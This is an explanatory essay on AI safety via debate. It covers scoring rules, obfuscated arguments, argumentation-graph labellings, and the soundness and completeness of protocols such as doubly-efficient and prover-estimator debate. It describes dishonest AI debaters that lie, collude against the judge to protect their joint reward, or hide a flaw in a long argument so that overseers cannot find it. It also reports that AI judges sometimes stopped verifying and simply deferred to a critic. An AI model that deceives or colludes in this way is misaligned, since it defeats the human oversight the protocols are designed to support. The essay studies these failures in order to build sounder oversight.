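A judge that only picked a winner would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge picks whichever gave the actual outcome the higher probability. The dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so its average score is about 0.09 lower.

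A more serious problem remained, which was that the protocol treats an argument as correct if the opponent can't find a flaw in it. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that the water had to travel equally far from each, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake in an argument for the opposite conclusion that used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Researchers have since tried to design protocols that can handle long arguments of this kind, where both debaters may know that the conclusion is false but neither can say which step fails.

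### Scoring every move

Irving and colleagues considered having the judge evaluate each step separately, with different agents at each step, so that no agent would have a reason to defend an earlier lie. But they noted that a judge may be unable to evaluate individual steps, just as a novice who can count the final score in Go may not know which moves were mistakes.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes a simpler way to score each move. His scheme relies on defeaters, which are counterarguments that the judge would accept as decisive if nothing further were said. Some defeaters are bad arguments, and the judge can't reliably tell which. Demski therefore assumes that every bad argument, including every bad defeater, has a defeater.

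One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each move, the judge evaluates it as though nothing will defeat it. If a move appears to decisively defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gets +1 and the opponent gets −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The debate stops when neither debater has more to say, or at random, with a fixed probability after each move. Scores accumulate, and later moves don't cancel earlier scores.

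Demski's example is a question about how to spend $100 that someone has found.

| Move | Statement | First debater | Second debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second: you may have to move somewhere that bans pets, so buy doughnuts for your colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | First: a friend would take the kitten, and your colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
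| 4 | Second: concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | −1 |

The kitten is the remaining proposal, but both debaters finish with a score of −1. The scores are used to train the debaters and don't identify a winner.

The size of the penalty matters because of the random stop. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but can think of a dishonest one that would convince the judge. Conceding scores 0. The dishonest reply scores +1 immediately, and an honest opponent will defeat it if the debate continues. If the debate has probability *p* of stopping first, and the penalty for being defeated is *L* points, the reply is worth on average

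1 − (1 − *p*)*L*.

With a penalty of 1, a lie gains *p* points on average, where *p* is the chance that the debate stops right after it. This is always positive. If *p* is 10%, lying gains 0.1 points on average, because one time in ten the liar gets the last word and keeps the point. With a penalty of 2, the average is 2*p* − 1, so at a 10% chance of stopping, the lie loses 0.8 points and conceding is better. The larger penalty no longer deters lying once the debate is at least 50% likely to end after the lie.

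The calculation assumes that the opponent always answers a lie. More generally, a convincing reply, honest or not, is worth making under Demski's scoring if the chance that the opponent will defeat it is below one half. A debater who has spotted a lie may therefore keep quiet, expecting the opponent to answer a correct objection with another lie that the judge believes.

### Should one debater's gain be the other's loss?

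A penalty of 1 would make Demski's scheme zero-sum, since the +1 and the −1 would cancel. He chose 2 instead, giving up a property that Vojtěch Kovařík had called critical in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). Kovařík sees debate as a way to get one AI system to expose the flaws in another's answer, and worries that changes which would improve a human discussion could remove the incentive to do so.

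In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but stay silent if it means both debaters lose. More generally, when the debaters' combined reward can vary, they have some reason to work together to protect it at the judge's expense. Irving and colleagues had raised a similar objection to rewarding both debaters for honesty. They argued that no one can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

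Demski replied that the example mainly shows the danger of penalising both debaters for an unclear debate, which his scheme doesn't do. But he accepted that the wider criticism could apply. Under his scoring, every successful objection lowers the debaters' combined total by 1, so together they do best if neither objects. If a debater can always find something that fools the judge, each can repeatedly gain 1 point while making the other lose 2. He compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a debater who doubts the opponent's honesty may do best to resign at once.

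He gave up zero-sum payoffs because they give a losing debater no reason to concede. If the judge names a winner only at the end, the loser might as well keep producing dishonest replies and hope to speak last. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, challenged this in the comments by separating two cases. If honest arguments eventually leave no dishonest reply that would convince the judge, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest debater wins under ordinary zero-sum rules. If instead every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from lying, so no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only stable strategy.

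Demski conceded, adding a note to the essay that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. In the comments, he wrote that its supposed benefit requires "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". He still thought training might favour honesty if dishonest replies always exist but are harder to find. The calculation about random stopping also still holds. If a protocol scores every move and may stop at any time, a penalty of 2 can deter lies that would be worth telling under a penalty of 1. But this doesn't show that debate in general needs such a penalty, and Kovařík's objection to it still stands.

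### Reading a transcript

Many recent experiments use open-ended debate, with few special rules. The debaters write ordinary prose, and a human or AI judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer or gives a probability. Carro and colleagues, for instance, had non-expert judges choose between two statements. Some experiments also assign the debaters' positions. According to Kenton and colleagues, a debater in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer to a two-choice question about a text.

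In Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, one copy of a model, called Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and another, called Bob, critiques the solution. Neither has to defend a particular answer. In a longer version, Alice then writes a rebuttal. Both can reason privately before each move, but the judge sees only their statements. The judge works through the problem step by step, then decides in favor of Alice or Bob.

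The same judge does this eight times independently. Alice's reward, *r*, is the fraction of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, before any penalty for exceeding the word limit. These rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but the best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game.

Under the judge's instructions, Alice wins if her original final answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not. The judge should ignore persuasive language and remember that Bob is told to look for flaws even in a correct solution. In the longer version, the judge should also ignore who spoke last and remember that Alice will defend her answer even if it is wrong. If her solution relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge should count it as incorrect, partly because she may have invented the theorem.

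A critique can fail even when it goes unanswered. One problem asked which values of *x* make three logarithmic expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Alice answered 64 and 1/4. Bob claimed that she had contradicted herself when she rejected *x* = 1, where the first term is zero. Alice could not reply in this version of the debate. The judge worked out that *x* = 1 gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which do not form a geometric sequence, and rejected Bob's objection. A judge who couldn't do the algebra would have had to trust one of the debaters.

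The burden of proof falls mainly on Alice. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that he may lie, because after training they keep only Alice's first move. Alice has to write a solution that will withstand a critique she hasn't seen and that Bob can adapt to her solution. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was still 1 − *r*, so confirming them could lower it.

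Each vote must go to one debater, even if the judge is undecided. If eight votes split evenly, both debaters get a reward of 0.5, but the judge may have been confident every time. A protocol can instead ask the judge for a probability, which records any doubt directly and which a developer can use as the reward.

| Procedure | What the judge values | An unanswered argument | Is "undecided" possible? | Burden of proof |
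|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single line of argument** (Irving and colleagues) | A debater, on the whole debate | Leaving one of several arguments unanswered is allowed; switching to a new line concedes | No, but a debater can win by showing that the question can't be answered | On whoever must answer the latest point, or whoever pleads ignorance |
| **Recursive protocol** (Barnes and colleagues) | The last contested claim, which decides the whole debate | It stands if the opponent can't identify a flaw | No, the judge must prefer the claim with or without the objection | On the objector, who must find the faulty step |
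| **Turn-by-turn scoring** (Demski) | Each move | It keeps its score, because the judge assumes nothing will defeat it | No such label; an unconvincing move scores 0 | On the debater who replies, who must offer an apparently decisive defeater |
| **Open-ended debate** (Kenton and colleagues) | A debater, according to whether Alice's original answer is correct | The judge may accept or reject it after checking | Not in a single vote; a probability near 0.5 can express doubt | Mainly on Alice, who proposes the answer |

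## When does a debate verdict agree with the grounded labelling?

Debate protocols can give different verdicts on the same exchange, but under strict conditions the verdict must match the grounded label of the opening argument. Real debates often violate those conditions, and each kind of violation can produce a wrong verdict.

### A derivation from the win-move game

The following result is a derivation from the win-move game, not a published theorem about AI debate. One debater opens with an argument, and the two then take turns under four conditions:

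1. Every move attacks the move just before it, and a debater who has no such move loses.
2. The judge recognises exactly the real attacks, which are the arrows in the graph.
3. Both debaters know the graph and play optimally.
4. Every line of attack ends, so there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each one attacks the one before it.

The first speaker then wins exactly when the opening argument is "in".

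To prove this, let X be any argument that a debater has just played. We show that X's speaker can force a win if X is "in", and that the other debater can if X is "out".

- If nothing attacks X, then X is "in". The other debater has no real attack to make and the judge will not accept a false one, so X's speaker wins.
- Otherwise, suppose the claim already holds for every attacker of X. If X is "in", all its attackers are "out", so X's speaker can beat whichever one the other debater plays. If X is "out", at least one attacker is "in", and the other debater wins by playing it.

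The fourth condition allows this induction to start from the unattacked arguments and reach every other one. It also guarantees that no argument is undecided.

Ludäscher and Xia's match between game positions and grounded labels gives the same answer, with the second speaker as the player about to move.

The judge in this derivation needs to check only one arrow per move, even if the debaters never mention most of the arguments in the graph.

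### When one path no longer stands for the whole tree

A single debate can stand for the whole tree of possible replies only if both debaters choose their moves well.

Take the holiday graph with the hotel objection:

**expedited service → passport too late → Bali ← hotels full**

Bali is "out", but Bob wins if Alice raises the passport instead of the hotels. If Alice has ten objections, Bob can answer nine of them, and she picks one at random, Bob wins 90% of the debates. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote would then make the wrong verdict almost certain. If Bob always gives the best available reply, the judge should instead reject Bali the first time he loses, because he would never lose if Bali were "in".

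Buhl and colleagues rely on this condition in their safety case. The safety case requires a protocol in which both debaters are honest when each plays a best response to the other, and training that brings real systems close to that equilibrium.

Even when the debaters are very capable, the verdict may differ from the grounded labelling. In cases like Barnes's debate about the water pipes, which researchers call "obfuscated arguments", the graph contains an attack on the flawed argument, but neither debater can make it because neither can find the flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this problem affects natural designs for protocols that explore only a limited path down a tree of subproblems.

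Some evidence suggests that the critic's ability matters in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote and defended a solution, and the weaker one judged it. Adding a critic improved the verdicts for three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer chains of attack and defence.

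### A judge who gets the arrows wrong

Much of the difficulty lies in the second condition. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, point out that argumentation theory assumes we already know which arguments defeat which. A debate judge has to work this out from what the debaters say.

Suppose the judge makes consistent mistakes that both debaters can predict. We can then draw a second graph, containing the attacks that this judge would accept. If every line of attack in it ends, the derivation applies to the second graph, and the verdict matches *its* grounded labelling. Two arguments are enough to show how that can differ from the real one:

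- **Missed attack:** a attacks b, but the judge doesn't see why. The real label of b is "out", yet b wins.
- **False attack:** a is irrelevant to b, but the judge thinks it refutes b. The real label of b is "in", yet b loses.

In a chain, one mistake can reverse every label below it. If the judge misses the point about the expedited service, the passport objection becomes "in", Bali "out" and Alaska "in". But a false attack does no harm if its target is already "out" or if the opponent can expose it.

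Style alone can affect which arguments people accept. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a six-move debate between AI systems. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments with professional jargon, logical fallacies, early framing or extra length. This moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges. The longer versions also contained an additional reason, so the arguments were not quite the same.

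AI judges may fail to check the attacks between arguments at all. In the two pairs that gained nothing from a critic, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it.

Some judges must decide something other than the grounded label. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline without a critic, the judge sees only Alice's solution. Nothing attacks it, so its grounded label is "in", and a judge who followed the label would accept every solution. But the judge's task, as in the full debate, is to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge can correctly reject a solution labelled "in", but only if it can check the mathematics.

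Heckett and Conitzer show that a judge can sometimes decide a debate without knowing which arguments attack which. In their example, a politician asks two biased economists for historical cases in which raising the minimum wage helped or harmed productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, and the politician wants to side with the one who has more. Each may submit only four, so the number of cases submitted doesn't show who has more. But the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases in advance, then choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the wrong side wins only about 0.2% of the time. The politician must verify the cases but doesn't have to decide whether one argument answers another.

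### A cycle, when the judge has to choose

In the dispute about Nixon's pacifism, two arguments attack each other:

**Quaker ⇄ Republican**

Both are undecided, and the corresponding game is a draw. A judge who has to name a winner needs a rule for such deadlocks. In a finite graph, the two simplest rules give these results under optimal play:

| Label of the opening argument | Deadlock counts against the first speaker | Deadlock counts for the first speaker |
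|---|---|---|
| In | First speaker wins | First speaker wins |
| Undecided | First speaker loses | First speaker wins |
| Out | First speaker loses | First speaker loses |

With the first rule, the first speaker still wins exactly when the opening argument is "in", but a loss no longer proves that the argument is "out". In the Nixon example, the first speaker loses with the first rule and wins with the second, so under either rule the verdict on his pacifism depends on who speaks first.

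A cycle matters only if it leaves the opening argument undecided. Dung's example of a wartime quarrel contains a cycle, but the charge of terrorism resolves it, and a debater who makes that charge wins in a finite number of moves.

Cycles arise easily when debaters can answer an argument by defending the opposite conclusion. In his discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski imagined a debater who correctly derives 2 + 2 = 4 from smaller sums. The opponent replies that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 is one less. When asked which step of the first argument is wrong, the opponent says finding it would take too long. If the debate then turns to the opponent's argument, the opponent can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever.

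Requiring each reply to attack a specific part of the previous argument would prevent this. Demski noted that Barnes and colleagues' recursive protocol doesn't quite do so, because both debaters present arguments and the dishonest one may choose which dispute to pursue. Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the resources.

When a judge must choose, the order of speaking may also influence the verdict directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second debater when the two take turns. To avoid this, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time. But then neither debater can answer the other's latest statement, so such a debate no longer meets the first condition.

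### Claims that rest on several others

Dung's graphs contain only attacks by one argument on another, but they can still represent a claim that depends on all its parts being true. In the debate about primes, the claim that there are nine primes up to 20 depended on there being five up to 10 and four more between 10 and 20. Refuting either part refutes the claim, so we can draw each refutation as an attack on the claim itself.

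This doesn't work if the claim can survive the loss of a part. Li and colleagues consider a statistical assumption that we would accept if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are three such papers, and an objection shows that one of them is wrong. The claim should survive one successful objection but not two against different papers. Ordinary arrows can't give both results:

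| Successful objections | Correct label for the claim | No arrows to the claim | An arrow from each objection to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | in | in | out |
| Two | out | in | out |

The graph needs a joint attack, in which two objections defeat the claim together but neither does so alone. One could instead add a compound argument, such as "papers 1 and 2 are both wrong", and let that attack the claim. But the number of compound arguments grows very quickly with the number of papers. If 99 papers all seem to support a claim, defeating it requires showing that 50 of them do not, and each of the about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 50 needs its own compound argument.

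The same difficulty arises when whoever wins one disputed subclaim wins the whole debate, because the first speaker could lose over one bad paper even though the other two are sound. Li and colleagues avoid this by making Alice state, for every paper, whether it supports the claim. Bob then disputes one of these statements. An honest Alice admits which papers don't support the claim, so Bob has no false statement to find.

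Bob often doesn't have to check every paper. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them support the claim, when at most half do. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from those she counts as supporting, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false statement. If the dispute continues through three levels of subclaims with the same odds at each, the chance of catching the lie in one debate may be as low as 1 in 64, so the protocol has to run many debates.

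If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be only 1 in 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that the claim is this sensitive to error. But 50 papers may in fact support it, so a claim that deserves the label "in" can lose unless Alice finds a way to argue for it that is less sensitive to error.

### If every bad argument has a defeater

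Judges can make mistakes without ruining the debate if someone can always explain those mistakes to them. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* builds on this idea with the example of a person who is supposed to check the length of a travelling salesman's route, but who approves any route the AI describes with words like "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. Demski assumes this person would correct the error after a sufficiently good explanation.

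Demski's general assumption is that bad arguments and bad defeaters always have defeaters. He adapted it from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate a person's values, there is always some way to explain to them why. Demski justifies the assumption by arguing that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could explain what was wrong with it.

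Here an arrow represents a reply that the judge would accept as decisive, whether or not it is sound. Suppose that every bad argument has a good defeater and no good argument has one. If we label good arguments "in" and bad ones "out", the labelling rules hold everywhere:

- Any attacker of a good argument must be bad, so all its attackers are "out".
- A bad argument has a good defeater, so at least one of its attackers is "in".

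No argument is undecided, so this is a stable labelling. If every line of attack also ends, then by Dung's theorem there is only one complete labelling, which is therefore the grounded one. With direct replies and optimal play, the first speaker then wins exactly when the opening argument is good. Good arguments may still face false objections that convince the judge, provided each objection has a good defeater.

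The word "good" in this assumption matters. In the graph

**g → b₂ → b₁**

let g be good and both b₁ and b₂ bad. Every bad argument has a defeater, as the original assumption requires. But g defeats b₂, which was the only objection to b₁, so b₁ is "in" and wins despite being bad. In the comments on his essay, Demski said that he should have stated the stronger version, in which dishonest arguments always have an honest defeater and honest ones never do.

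### Does this make every question checkable?

Researchers have usually justified debate with factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard questions break down into parts a person can check. In the comments, Shah distinguished two versions. In the strong version, a person can answer any question directly, or split it into smaller questions and combine their answers. The weak version requires only that every correct answer has *some* tree of smaller questions and answers in which a person could check each step. Debate needs only the weak version because finding the tree is the debaters' job.

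Demski wanted to justify debate without either version. Shah replied that the assumption about defeaters already implied the weak one. Take a correct answer A, let B be its best defeater, and let C be the best defeater of B. Shah's tree for A contains these questions:

1. What is the best defeater of A? (B.)
2. Does B defeat A if nobody replies? (Yes.)
3. Does B still defeat A after all the replies? (No, because C defeats B.)

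The third answer leads to a smaller tree about C, and so on until a debater concedes.

Demski objected, among other things, that a person can't check the first answer. That answer is reliable only if the debaters play optimally, but weak factored cognition requires that a person can check every endpoint of the tree.

He also objected that his assumption concerns bad arguments, and doesn't guarantee that a correct answer has any argument in its favour. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of it survives. "Fish" is the correct answer, but an opponent can truthfully object that nothing supports it. No argument defeats that objection, so "fish" is labelled "out".

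Shah agreed that a debate would not produce the answer "fish". He had been thinking of an honest answer as one whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters left, so the honest answer about Plato's lunch would be that we can't know. Demski accepted Shah's argument under that kind of definition, but thought it then had little to do with factored cognition. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply the weak version. This seems right, because a rule for which arguments survive criticism doesn't determine which questions have answers that anyone can support.

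### When every argument has a convincing reply

The assumption is least helpful if a clever enough debater can always find a reply that the judge will accept. Lines of attack then need never end, as in Prakken's infinite chain:

**… → a₄ → a₃ → a₂ → a₁**

If the odd-numbered arguments are good and the even-numbered ones bad, even the stronger version of Demski's assumption holds, because every bad argument has a good defeater and only bad arguments attack good ones. The assumption also holds if the even-numbered arguments are the good ones. Both labellings are stable, and the grounded labelling leaves every argument undecided. Debaters therefore cannot tell honesty from dishonesty using the graph, which was the basis of Shah's objection to Demski's scoring rule.

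If true defeaters are easier to find than false ones, as Demski hoped, the result depends on how well the debaters search, which the graph doesn't record. By his rough estimate, his scoring rule generally favours honesty only if the easiest lie is at least twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. He also suggested that a system already trained to be honest might stay honest, because small changes during training would make it lie badly before it could lie well. He admitted that he became somewhat less confident in debate after spelling out this argument.

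Carro and colleagues report a result that bears on whether false positions are harder to defend. They gave AI judges either a true or a false background belief, showed them a debate, and then had them discuss it in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The same-model result may mean that false positions were more persuasive, or only that judges instructed to hold a false belief committed to it more strongly.

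## What do soundness and completeness mean for a debate protocol?

Rohin Shah's objection to Demski applies to any protocol. If every argument has a reply that the judge would find convincing, no set of rules can separate honesty from lying. In theoretical work on debate, researchers therefore usually start from claims that break down into steps a person can judge, and ask whether the debaters can lead the judge to the right step. Researchers want a protocol to provide two guarantees, completeness and soundness.

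Logicians also use the terms "soundness" and "completeness" for argument games, where the correct outcome depends on an argument's label in a given graph. In a debate protocol, it depends on whether the claim is true. Bob can win a sound argument game by citing a passport service that doesn't exist, but a sound debate protocol has to give Alice a way to expose the invention.

### The two guarantees

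Suppose Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest Bob wins with high probability, whatever Alice does. The judge accepts the false claim with probability at most *s*.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires *c* to be above one half and *s* to be below it. A judge can easily achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

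With *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5, one debate is weak evidence, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right more than 97% of the time. Repetition helps here because the honest debater is more likely to win each debate. It made things worse in the earlier example, where Alice picked one of ten objections to Bali at random, because she usually picked a bad one. Neither guarantee covers a debate in which both sides lie or the honest side plays badly.

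In these definitions, the true answer to a hard question is whatever an agreed procedure would give if people could answer every simple yes-or-no question it raises, however many there are. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers these simple questions, so if people consistently misjudge one kind of step, a sound protocol will reproduce their mistake. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a separate assumption in its plan for using debate.

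The honest strategy must also be computationally feasible. Irving and colleagues' original proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find a flaw if there was one. Real systems have limited computing power, so they can't always do this.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw exists but which neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 is prime:

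1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no smaller prime factor than itself above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false, but not which. Anyone who could reliably tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody has a practical way to factor a number this large.

The dishonest debater can attack the honest debater's argument in the same way. That argument relies on a proof that the test works, and the dishonest debater can insist that the proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error but can't point to it. If the judge checks a step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

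Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake suggests there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano saw no similar reply for the physics problems they gave to human debaters.

They also describe a way to build such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the wrong answer. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, so the debater almost certainly has a false subclaim to build on, without knowing which one it is.

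Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed parts of two honest arguments about physics problems. Each diagram covered less than half of its argument and already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. If an argument needs 60 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%.

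The judge therefore has no good general policy. If the judge accepts every argument until someone finds its flaw, obfuscated arguments win and the protocol is unsound. The judge could instead reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, but then true claims would lose and the protocol would be incomplete.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when checking it at random would reveal any flaw in it. The argument must either be short enough to check or remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols have used one of these two approaches.

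### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument short enough for the debaters to check completely. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

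If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by predicting what a person would say about each step. If every step is right, Bob has no error to point out. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other debater does.

The name refers to the work required of the honest debater and of the human judges. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. If a model drafted a contract of thousands of sentences, people would have to judge only a small, fixed number of them to provide the training signal.

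But people often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which human answers are random. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She estimates that 75% of people would see such a flaw in one study. To decide whether the study counts as flawed, the protocol takes a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of each debater, adds the two, and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out. Neither debater can steer the result as long as the other's number is random. If Bob thinks the 75% estimate is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then asks a sample of people about the study.

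This version guarantees only *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. Small errors in many estimates could add up to a large error in the final answer, so the proof also assumes a limit, *K*, on this effect. If the probability of every individual judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most about *K* percentage points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*².

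The number of judgements is fixed but large. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge must detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's estimate. Those constants seem chosen to keep the proof simple, and a practical version would need far lower ones.

The main limitation is the length of the argument. A system that writes software would have to document why every part of the program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. If a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the complete argument has a million steps.

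*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows why it doesn't work for Alice to write only the first 1,000 steps and then explain in full the one Bob picks. Together they would need only about 2,000 steps, but Alice can include steps that neither debater knows how to settle, and get exactly one of them wrong. Bob can't tell which one to pick without working through all the explanations, which again takes a million steps.

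### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) instead rely on robust arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Under their protocol, first published in 2025, Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and no longer has to find the false step.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
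2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
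5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with it from step 2. At the last level, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human judgement instead of a random draw.

Whatever Alice gains Bob loses, and the stakes grow at each level.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick one to challenge, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one and loses.

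Here he can say that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the random draw. Each subclaim now has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose she chooses one, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is

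(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.

She can profit only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities leave out.

This puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice has only a small error to exploit. With 1,000 subclaims, he would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each.

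The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In the example, a 10% chance of error in each subclaim was enough to change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10. A claim that most published studies support a drug is much more stable if two thirds of them do, with ρ = 4. (An early version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

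For an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, the guarantees are:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, she can be sure of an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob holds her average payoff to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a bounded factor.

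Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice can find only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but she can't gain by giving false answers.

Both guarantees concern payoffs. The soundness guarantee is weaker than the definition at the start of this section in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. It also allows Bob's strategy to depend on Alice's. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium of this kind, if the conditions for completeness almost always hold.

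The extra computing power Bob needs may be a practical obstacle. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. It therefore shows that a good enough strategy exists, but training would have to find it another way.

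### Making fragile arguments lose

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob only has to work out how easily errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion. He doesn't have to find flaws or estimate probabilities.

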